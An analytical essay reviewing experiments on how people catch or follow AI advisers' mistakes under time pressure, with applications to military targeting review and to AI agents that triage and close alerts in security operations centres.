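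Effective safeguards may be unpopular. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that steps designed to make people think for themselves reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations of its advice did, but mostly helped people who enjoyed effortful thinking. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes earlier research in which users gave the lowest ratings to the steps that worked best. A command that asks its operators which steps to drop may therefore lose the most useful ones.

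Talbert thinks evaluation criteria and career risk shape behaviour as strongly as software does. An officer who refuses a target lowers the day's count, and if the refusal was right, no one sees the disaster it prevented. Speaking up can also be dangerous. Hanauer and Connell report that before the Hamas attack, a senior Israeli commander threatened a border sentry with court-martial if she kept reporting "nonsense".

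The pressure grows with the tempo. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports Project Maven's claim that it can now support 5,000 targets in a single day. An extra minute on each target would need about 15 more people, which a large military could supply. So if a command sets its own tempo and still refuses the extra minute, a staff shortage is unlikely to be the whole reason.

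An organisation can make good refusals visible by borrowing a technique from airport security. Cymek describes how X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons among the real bags to improve the detection of real weapons. A strike cell could insert false targets among its proposals, remove them before any weapon could receive them, and credit officers for each one they refused. It could also count how many written reasons officers had copied from earlier ones. Talbert does not propose either measure, and a cell would have to try them in exercises first.

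Independent checks also need funding that continues when priorities change. The Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm included red teams, at times as a separate step in targeting, to help prevent targets from being misidentified. According to the Pentagon's inspector general, DoD OIG (2026), the Army reopened its red-team school in August 2023. In February 2025 senior officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing parts of the programme, and the Army stopped paying for the school's instructors even though the Secretary had not announced a decision. Officials on the Joint Staff and in the combatant commands told the inspector general that cutting the programme's money and staff raised the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes.

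## Do people under time pressure catch an AI adviser's mistakes?

Case-by-case approval, smaller staffs and separated roles all depend on somebody noticing when an AI adviser is wrong. Supporters of pre-set limits doubt that anyone will notice with only seconds to decide. The experiments partly support both sides. People in a hurry still catch some of an adviser's mistakes, but they catch fewer if they see the advice before forming their own view. Time pressure can also make them ignore correct advice.

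### Advice before or after a first judgement

The trainee teachers in Yan's experiment copied less bad advice when they judged first, but they were not short of time. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) introduced time pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In the larger of their two online experiments, 316 people in the United States spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien had its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, so participants could work out every answer from the screen. The AI adviser recommended the best medicine in about 60% of cases, a correct but inferior one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%.

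One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's advice together with the question, a third answered first and could revise after seeing the advice, and a fourth got a random mixture of the three. Some people in each group had two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one suggesting 60 seconds per alien. When the second timer ran out, its digits turned red and nothing else happened, so the pressure was mild by military standards.

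| Group | Score without timers | Score with timers | Seconds per case without timers | Seconds per case with timers | Bad advice followed without timers | Bad advice followed with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

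"Bad advice" here includes recommendations of the inferior medicines, which earned half marks. With the timers on, people who saw the advice first avoided 41% of the bad recommendations, compared with 59% without them. They may have corrected fewer than 41% of the mistakes, because someone who avoided the AI's answer could still choose another wrong one. People who gave their own answer before seeing the advice avoided 56% with the timers on.

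The two groups nevertheless had about the same overall score, and the advice-first group was faster. At the groups' average speeds, a person shown the advice first would finish about 29 cases in 20 minutes, compared with 22 for someone who answered first. Showing the advice first may be better for a queue of low-stakes, reversible decisions. For strikes, many commanders would be willing to take 14 more seconds to avoid more of the bad recommendations, but a destroyer captain with 9 to 15 seconds in total would not have that extra time.

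People also benefited more from the AI when they were rushed. Timers lowered performance by 15 points for people without AI, but by only about 3 points for people with its advice. Removing a fallible adviser to prevent over-reliance could therefore make a rushed team perform worse.

People differed a good deal in how much they relied on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two halves by how often they followed bad advice. The half that followed it less often did better than both the AI alone and people without AI, while under time pressure the other half did no better than the AI alone. Participants' behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in for the second ten, so an organisation could use a short test to identify its more deferential reviewers. In an exploratory analysis of the mixture group under time pressure, the more deferential participants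 scored 70% on hard cases when they answered before seeing the advice, against 55% when they saw the advice first.

The smaller experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. People who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after the timers were gone. In the advice-first group, the rate of following bad advice was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be chance. The difference may have been small because people were still hurrying in the untimed blocks. If this habit also forms in control rooms, crews that have just handled an emergency may rush the routine cases that follow.

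### Time to look and time to reconsider

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to respond to advice. All participants gave an initial answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, less time to study the problem did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and less time to respond to the advice usually reduced it.

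Judging first may therefore protect people from bad advice partly by making them slower to accept any advice. An operator who commits to an answer and then has two seconds to reconsider is likely to leave good advice unused too. A team that uses this order needs to reserve time for operators to reconsider their first judgement.

Two other timed experiments used tasks closer to security work. In a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey, people screening luggage had 4.5 or 9 seconds for each X-ray image. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that the shorter limit affected performance with or without a decision aid, and that people with an aid agreed with many of its wrong recommendations. In a 2024 study by Tatasciore and Loft, participants accepted or rejected advice about which unmanned vehicle to send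 on a mission. They detected fewer of the wrong recommendations with 12 seconds than with 25, though most strike cells have far more time than either.

### Identifying aircraft

In the largest experiment with a military task, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to say whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most cases they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

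People changed their answers in 23% of the cases with advice. Those with a little background in AI relied on it most. Their estimated probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so this doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

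The participants also did barely better than chance in untimed practice, identifying an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little reason to refuse advice, so the experiment is better evidence of who is drawn to AI than of whether competent operators defer to it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% right in practice against the civilians' 52%. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, wrong AI advice led cadets to switch to the wrong answer in about 8% of cases and civilians in about 18%. These estimates adjust for practice scores, AI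 background and other differences. The study's more prominent figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because their totals include trials in which the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the count seems to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the total number of easier rounds in which they had AI advice.

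The cadets' resistance to bad advice is encouraging for supporters of human approval, but it may not come from training, since the two surveys were three years apart and West Point selects its students. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as sensible trust, though the description had no bearing on whether the advice in the experiment was right. Experience does not reliably protect people either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes research in which less experienced radiologists seemed more willing to follow an AI system, but also a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

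The cadets' task, recognising aircraft by shape, resembles one small part of air defence. They worked alone, with no radar track and no ship at risk, and the time limit applied to their first identification, before they received advice. In real air defence, rejecting a machine's correct output can be as deadly as accepting a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

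Salatino and colleagues tested a task closer to a strike decision. They had 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators who had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. The participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60% of the dilemmas. Only the type of scenario significantly affected these choices. The researchers don't report how often participants caught wrong advice.

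It did find a small change in how responsible people felt. On a scale from −100 to 100, ratings averaged 75 without AI and 69 with it. They averaged 73 when people had 15 seconds and 71 when they had four. Officers remain legally answerable however they feel, but those who feel less responsible may check less carefully.

### Misleading advice with two and a half seconds to respond

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) set a much tighter time limit in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*. Seventeen people watched a virtual landscape from a simulated drone, in poor night-time visibility, and decided whether objects on the ground were targets. A marker appeared over each object for 2.5 seconds, and its colour showed the AI's verdict. One version of the AI answered immediately and was right 78% of the time, while the other took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

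When the AI was right, people were right in 90% of cases with the slow version and 87% with the fast one. When the AI was wrong, they were right in 61% of cases with the slow version and 50% with the fast one, which is the rate expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

Baker and colleagues then simulated teams by combining the individual answers. When the AI was wrong, simulated teams of eight reached 74% accuracy with the fast version and 100% with the slow one. Their explanation is that an instant cue pushes everyone into the same mistake, so adding people cancels out fewer errors. If that is right, a second reviewer who sees the same coloured marker at the same moment adds less protection than the headcount suggests, which is consistent with Cymek's work on paired inspectors.

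The participants never worked as teams, though, whereas real colleagues can argue. The experiment also changed the AI's speed and accuracy together, so people may have resisted the slow AI because they had a second to look for themselves or because its error rate was different. The paper also describes the workload inconsistently, first as constant and then as alternating between blocks. Delaying a cue by a second so that the operator looks first is still easy to try, and a proper test would use one AI with two different delays.

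### The effort of checking

A reviewer can rationally accept worse advice than their own judgement would provide, because checking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right and *h* the probability that the person would be right after working on the case. Let *e* be the effort of doing so, *r* the person's reward for a right answer and *k* the penalty for a wrong one. Accepting the advice is worth *a* × *r* − (1 − *a*) × *k*. Working on the case is worth *h* × *r* − (1 − *h*) × *k* − *e*. The person does better by accepting whenever

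*a* ≥ *h* − *e* / (*r* + *k*)

Suppose the person would be right 80% of the time and the AI 70%. If the effort is 2 and the reward and penalty add up to 10, the threshold is 0.80 − 2/10 = 0.60. The AI's accuracy is above that, so the person accepts its advice despite being more accurate. They would start to check only if the reward and penalty together exceeded 20 or the effort fell below 1. Time pressure raises *e* because time spent on one case is taken from the others. The penalty in the formula includes only what the reviewer suffers, so it can be very small even when a wrong strike is a catastrophe for the people it hits, particularly if nobody investigates.

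Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or worked on the photograph themselves. One group earned six pence for every right answer. A second earned three pence, plus three more if they had solved it themselves. A third earned three pence, plus a bonus of six only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

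| Pay scheme | AI answer accepted outright | Photographs completed | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 25.4 | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every case | 13% | 26.9 | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus on low-confidence cases | 20% | 23.6 | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The targeted bonus raised accuracy by about seven points where human judgement was most useful. But people who received it worked more slowly, so they got roughly 15 photographs right in five minutes, compared with 16 for people with no bonus. The accuracy gain is also less certain than the fall in reliance. Holstein and colleagues call it highly significant, but with 60 people in each group, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation would ordinarily be too small to distinguish from chance.

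The bonus on every case mostly encouraged people to appear to be doing the work. People offered it often chose to solve a photograph and then submitted the AI's answer anyway, at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% without a bonus. A command that rewarded officers for every independent assessment could get the same result. Rewarding good judgement on low-confidence cases would be better targeted, but it wouldn't help with wrong recommendations that the AI makes with high confidence.

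### Phishing emails and network intrusions

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, studied two tasks that people do in security operations centres. Thirty-four people sorted emails into phishing and legitimate ones, and 24 people with a computing background, none of them professional analysts, judged whether samples of network traffic showed an intrusion. Everyone worked both alone and with a language model they could question. They worked alone first, except for some of the email group, who started with the model.

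| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, people alone | 73% | 91% |
| Phishing, model alone | 60% | 100% |
| Phishing, together | 77% | 94% |
| Intrusions, people alone | 73% | 59% |
| Intrusions, model alone | 100% | 50% |
| Intrusions, together | 78% | 75% |

In the intrusion task, people working with the model found more attacks than either did alone, though they raised false alarms that the model alone did not. Across both tasks, people corrected a mistake after right advice 28 times, ignored right advice 14 times, and abandoned a right answer after wrong advice eight times. In the phishing task, the odds that people followed an answer were nearly five times as high when it was firmly worded. Firm wording is a poor guide if firmly worded answers aren't more likely to be right.

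The results are promising for triage, but the evidence is limited. Each participant judged two traffic samples alone and then two with help, so practice or easier samples could explain some of the improvement. The models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, are several generations old. Sessions lasted 30 or 60 minutes, and participants had time to ask follow-up questions. A SOC analyst with seven minutes per alert and more alerts waiting might ask one question or none.

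### Emergency calls in Copenhagen

Emergency dispatchers work under time pressure because they have to recognise a cardiac arrest from what a frightened caller says, so that someone can start resuscitation at once. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested an AI alert in a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service. Software transcribed calls as they happened and flagged 5,242 of about 169,000 as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert for roughly half of the flagged calls, chosen at random, and followed the normal procedure without an alert for the rest.

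Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed cardiac arrests with the alert (296 of 318) and 90.5% without it (304 of 336), a gap that could easily be chance. The alert made little difference even though the software on its own detected a larger share of arrests than dispatchers did without its help (85% against 77.5%).

One reason is that the software had little to add, because dispatchers without the alert already caught nine in ten of the arrests it flagged. Another possible reason is that dispatchers had learned that most alerts were false, since only one flagged call in eight was a confirmed arrest. The tool also gave no reasons for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes, and a dispatcher in the middle of a call had no quick way to judge whether an alert was correct.

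The trial is closer to a police or military control room than any of the laboratory studies, because trained staff handled real calls in which seconds mattered. But it measured whether people use correct advice, not whether they catch wrong advice. A dispatcher who wrongly treats a call as a cardiac arrest also usually does much less harm than one who misses an arrest, whereas in air defence a false alarm and a missed threat can both kill.

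### When a reviewer adds value

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to improve on the better of the two when people alone outperformed the AI, and to do worse when the AI alone outperformed people. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the AI alone probably now outperforms people in more tasks. But a combination that does worse than the AI alone can still do far better than people alone, as it did for many of the hurried participants prescribing to aliens.

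A short calculation shows why a strong AI is hard to improve on. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the earlier formula for the value of a check reduces to a comparison of two ratios. With *p* for the AI's error rate, *c* for the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *w* for the share of right advice that the reviewer wrongly overturns, the reviewer raises accuracy only if

*c* / *w* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

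With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. At 99%, the figure is 99 times. The results of Baker and colleagues fall on either side of the line:

| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 78% right | 90% right |
| Errors caught (*c*) | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Right advice lost (*w*) | 12.9% | 9.7% |
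| Ratio achieved | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Ratio needed | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| Person with AI | about 79% right | about 87% right |

People caught a larger share of the errors made by the slow, more accurate AI, but it made so few that their wrong rejections of its correct advice outweighed the benefit. Their review made this AI's results slightly worse and the weaker AI's slightly better. Whether review helps also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If following a wrong recommendation does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, reviewing the 90% accurate system helps as long as people are more likely to overturn wrong advice than right advice, and these participants were, by a wide margin.

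Reviewers can improve their ratio most by using information the AI doesn't have. Suppose an AI labels 100 contacts hostile and ten of them are friendly. A reviewer who looks at the same radar tracks as the AI might hold fire on five of the ten friendly contacts, but also on nine of the 90 real threats. That ratio of 5 is too low to raise accuracy. A reviewer with an up-to-date list of friendly flights might hold fire on nine of the friendly contacts and only one real threat, a ratio of 81, without being any cleverer or more sceptical. The Copenhagen dispatchers had no such advantage, because they and their software were listening to the same call.

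When a reviewer and the AI have the same information, the reviewer can still help if they are better at some kinds of case and the organisation knows which ones. People in the photograph experiment did better than the AI on some images and worse on others, and the targeted bonus helped because it directed them to images where the AI's confidence was lower. Similarly, a SOC could send analysts the alerts that resemble the AI's past mistakes and let the AI handle the kinds of alert on which analysts have a worse record. Most approval rules ask people to give every case equal attention, so reviewers spend much of their time on the cases where they are most likely to do harm.

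Neither advantage helps unless the reviewer has time to use it. An organisation therefore has to measure *c* and *w* at the pace its people actually work, because untimed trials will overstate how well reviewers perform on the job.

These experiments may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because their AI systems were wrong so often. Baker and colleagues used error rates of 10% and 22%, and the advice about aircraft was wrong about half the time. Participants soon learned to expect mistakes. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors made by an adviser that is right 99% of the time, which is when the calculation requires them to be best at telling good advice from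 bad.

Measuring how often people catch the adviser's errors is also slow when errors are rare. Estimating the rate to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 errors, and a 99% accurate adviser would take about 10,000 cases to make that many. Planting false cases, as airport security does, would supply errors sooner, but the planted cases have to be rare too, or reviewers will become more watchful than usual.

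## What happens when AI decides which cases people see?

A reviewer can correct an AI adviser's mistake only if the case reaches them. In a SOC, software increasingly determines which cases analysts see, by sorting the queue or closing alerts before anyone reads them. If it closes an alert about a real attack, the analyst receives no advice to check. Talbert's triage trap is the same problem in a military setting, but SOCs have measured it far better.

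### Why SOCs let software close alerts

SOCs usually work in tiers. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) describes one at a university, where the tier-1 analysts are students. They take alerts from the queue, collect evidence from several unconnected tools, and either close each alert as a false positive or escalate it. Tier-2 analysts, who have wider access to internal systems, investigate the escalated alerts and choose a response. Managers review incident reports and train the students. A closed alert may never be reviewed again, so the most junior analysts make the decisions that are hardest to correct.

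Security teams also receive far more alerts than they can investigate. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, working without breaks, to give each alert ten minutes. Fuchs, who wrote the paper, says nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. A vendor sponsored the paper, but the staffing figure is simple arithmetic.

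Very few of these alerts are real attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large site where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At 4,500 alerts a day, that is roughly one such alert every two days. A filter that caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless alerts would still send analysts about 45 alerts a day, of which about one in 100 would be real.

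If an AI sorts the queue and analysts only ever reach the top half, ranking an alert in the bottom half has the same effect as closing it, except that nobody has recorded a decision.

### Automated, assisted and joint work

Ndichu and colleagues use a framework that divides SOC work into automation, augmentation and collaboration. In automated work, software decides the case. For example, Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent resolves alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves the rest open for an analyst. *CORTEX* (2025) also mentions AACT, which imitates analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones.

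In AI-assisted work, the analyst still makes the decisions. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts mostly asked it to explain commands and other technical data or to improve their writing, usually in one to three exchanges, and kept the decisions for themselves. They had little opportunity to delegate decisions, because GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems and the rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. The queries also predate agents that can search a SOC's logs by themselves.

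In joint work, the analyst and an agent investigate together, and the analyst can redirect the agent. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the agent as an apprentice that learns from the analyst's corrections. Commercial products are also moving towards agents that investigate. *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams* (Daws, 2026) reports a November preview of agents that look into alerts and propose responses with supporting evidence.

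Many SOCs have adopted AI without deciding which kind of work it should do. In the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Research offers limited guidance because only a few of the 87 core studies in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues tested a system in a working SOC.

### The Microsoft trial

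The best evidence on automatic closing concerns phishing. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, had 167 professional security analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Five were malicious, and the AI agent had supposedly flagged four of them and cleared the fifth. Of the 20 harmless ones, it had supposedly cleared 19 and flagged one.

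The two errors were planted. The agent had judged all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts and attached justifications that suited the wrong answer. Bono then assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- **Control (52 analysts).** They saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- **Aware (56 analysts).** They saw the five flagged emails first, along with the agent's verdicts and reasons. They knew that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones were right.
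- **Blind (59 analysts).** They saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but with no verdicts and no mention of AI.

Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a correctly identified threat earned four times as many points as a correctly identified harmless email.

In normal use, Microsoft's agent closes the emails it clears. The aware group read them anyway, so Bono calculated the effect of automatic closing by combining the analysts' answers on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. On that basis, the agent helped analysts find up to 6.5 times as many threats per minute. About 83% of the gain came from sorting, which meant analysts didn't have to read the cleared emails, and 17% came from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

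The figure of 6.5 assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. Microsoft measured the agent's precision and recall at about 80% on larger samples, and at that level the gain falls to 5.0, or to 3.1 if a fifth of the emails are malicious. Microsoft (2026) later announced that the agent "identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone". Without "per minute", that claim can't be right, because analysts without the agent already found 79% of the threats.

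With an 80% accurate agent and automatic closing, the analysts and agent together found 70% of threats. After adjustment for experience, their detection rate was about four percentage points lower than the control group's, a difference that could be due to chance. Bono concludes that the productivity gains don't reduce protection. However, the acceptable difference suggested in the study was three points, and a trial this small can't rule out a larger loss.

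The agent's verdicts also affected what analysts noticed. Aware analysts missed 46% of the threats that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for the control group, who saw no verdicts. They showed no such deference when the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email as malicious. In those cases, 54% of aware analysts called the email malicious, compared with 48% of the control group.

These figures warrant caution for several reasons. Bono works for the company that sells the agent. Each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared threat, so the study is comparing about 26 misses among 56 people with nine among 52. The planted errors involved emails that the agent had recognised as malicious, and people may find its real misses harder to spot. Aware analysts also read the cleared emails last, which may have made them less alert. The blind group's accuracy on the cleared threats could separate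 the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report it.

The reading times seem to be labelled with the wrong unit. The reported averages for the aware group are 2.8 seconds for a malicious email, 1.8 for a harmless one and 50.5 for the whole queue. The per-email averages are consistent with the total, but nobody could open and examine 25 emails in 50 seconds, so the unit is almost certainly minutes.

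### What reading the cleared mail would add

Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent flags 80 of them. If analysts confirm 88% of those, as the aware group did, they find about 70. The other 20 malicious emails are among those the agent cleared. If analysts also read all the cleared emails, at roughly 1.8 minutes each, and miss 46% of the threats among them, they find about 11 more.

At the trial's proportions, the 100 threats would arrive among 500 emails, and the agent would clear 400. The table applies the trial's rates to that queue. Its last row assumes that people who haven't seen the verdicts would read the cleared mail the way the control group did.

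| Arrangement | Threats found | Harmless emails flagged | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts read everything without AI | 79 | about 140 | 19 hours |
| Agent closes the mail it clears | 70 | about 11 | 4 hours |
| Analysts see the verdicts and read everything | 81 | about 64 | 17 hours |
| Other people read the cleared mail without seeing the verdicts | 87 | about 144 | 20 hours |

In the trial, analysts disagreed with the agent on more than half of the threats it had wrongly cleared, although Bono argues that showing them the cleared mail brings little benefit because they "are likely to agree with the agent anyway". Having analysts read the cleared mail would raise the number of threats found by about 15%, a substantial benefit if one successful phishing email can give an intruder access to the network.

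The stronger argument for automatic closing is the time it takes to find those threats. Each of the extra 11 takes a little over an hour of reading, compared with less than four minutes for each threat among the flagged mail. That time increases as threats become rarer. Microsoft reports that in most organisations more than 90% of reported emails are harmless. If exactly 90% were, each extra threat would take about two and a half hours to find. An analyst might find more threats by spending that time on other unexamined alerts.

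A team that can't read everything should also compare the agent's results with its own current results. If analysts without AI read only half of the 500 emails, chosen arbitrarily, they find about 40 threats. With the agent, they find 70 in less than half the time. Automatic closing is much harder to justify in a small organisation that already reads all its reported mail.

### Blind checks on closed cases

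An organisation can have people who haven't seen the agent's verdicts check a random sample of the cleared mail, rather than all or none of it. The sample has to be mixed with flagged emails, or the reviewers will know that the agent cleared everything they are checking.

In the example, a 10% sample would be 40 emails and take about an hour and a half to review at the control group's pace. It would contain two missed threats on average, so reviewing it would recover few of the threats the agent missed. But it would let the organisation estimate how many threats the agent is missing, and notice if that number rises after a software update or a change in attackers' methods.

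The estimate needs care because the control group also flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared. At that rate, the checkers would flag about 15 of the 40 emails, and 13 of them would be false alarms. A tier-2 analyst would have to confirm each flag before the organisation counted it as an agent error. The organisation should also allow for threats that the checkers miss.

Microsoft's documentation describes no such sampling. The agent's performance page shows its daily activity, triage time and use of computing capacity, none of which would reveal a missed attack. But the agent tags every incident it handles, so a SOC could draw its own sample. Sampling matters more now that Microsoft is extending the agent, in preview, to alerts about cloud systems and compromised accounts, since Bono's trial tested only phishing.

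Random sampling works for phishing reports because threats are fairly common among them. If only one network alert in 10,000 is a real attack and the agent misses a fifth of attacks, about one in every 50,000 closed alerts is a missed attack. At ten minutes per check, finding one by random sampling would take more than 8,000 hours. For such alerts, a SOC would do better to stage harmless test attacks, see whether the agent closes the resulting alerts, and concentrate its checks on closures based on little evidence.

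### Why agents close real attacks

Agents sometimes close a case because they have found nothing. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack. Agents built on GPT-4.1 investigated 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them related to the attack, and decided whether to dismiss or escalate each one. Tsegai and colleagues tried five common ways of organising the agents' work, and with each one the agents missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

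In one design, the agent chose each search based on the previous result. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, but only 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean the agent searched for the wrong thing.

Asking the agent to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one design, self-review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The agent made most of the reversals in the first design without any new evidence.

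Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that divides the work among four agents. The first plans the investigation and commits to a verdict, and the second runs the searches. The third challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. The fourth makes the final decision or asks for more evidence, and it requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than the other designs do. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the other designs. Even with a small open model, AIDA scored well above all five other designs.

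This supports separating roles among agents, but the test was easier than it looks. Two rules for detecting web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have beaten AIDA, missing only 2.2% of the attack alerts and raising no false alarms. On a real network, harmless traffic would trigger such rules too. AIDA's designers had also studied how the other agents failed on the same alerts before testing AIDA on them.

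*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), a Norwegian study, found an even larger effect of workflow. Four language models were given a summary of the network logs and an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". Without further help, no model identified the attack in any of 100 runs. In the full workflow, the model first chose from a set of prepared searches and added its own keyword search. It then summarised the results and either gave a verdict or requested one more round. With this workflow, the models identified the attack in 93% of runs on average.

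The rise from 0 to 93% makes the simpler arrangement look more dangerous than it is. Two of the models had answered "uncertain" in almost every run, and a SOC could send those cases to an analyst. If it did, the models would have wrongly closed the attack in 34% of runs without the workflow and about 2% with it. That is still a large improvement, but it comes from one attack scenario, and the models in the simpler arrangement could not look at the detailed logs.

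The study also illustrates how a model can be too cautious to save any work. With the workflow, GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time but answered "uncertain" in every harmless run, so analysts would still have to check them all. Claude 3 Haiku, the older model, correctly cleared 89% of the harmless runs and never cleared the attack. A SOC should therefore test the model and the workflow together, and measure the work they save as well as the attacks they miss.

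Some agents already miss few attacks in tests. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports an agent that missed 14 of 475 real threats (3%) and raised false alarms in 85 of 319 harmless cases. According to the same paper, experienced analysts under time pressure typically miss 10 to 15% of threats. If an agent does as well on a SOC's own alerts, the SOC could miss more attacks by sending every case to a person first.

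### What analysts know that agents don't

Analysts can still improve on an agent's verdict when they know something about the organisation that its tools don't record. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university SOC and built an agent that gathers evidence and drafts a report. The agent could read the SOC's systems but not change them, and an analyst made every decision. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts they chose themselves.

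The analysts used at least part of the agent's text in 91% of their final reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% of cases. The agent marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of encrypted tunnel, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices.

The agent and the analyst disagreed outright in seven cases, and each time the agent had called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the agent and the other six judgement calls. Since nobody independently established what had happened, the analysts may have closed a real attack. The analysts also removed an action the agent had recommended in 34 cases and never added a stronger one. At this SOC, human review mainly prevented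 unnecessary responses, and there is little sign that it caught attacks the agent had overlooked.

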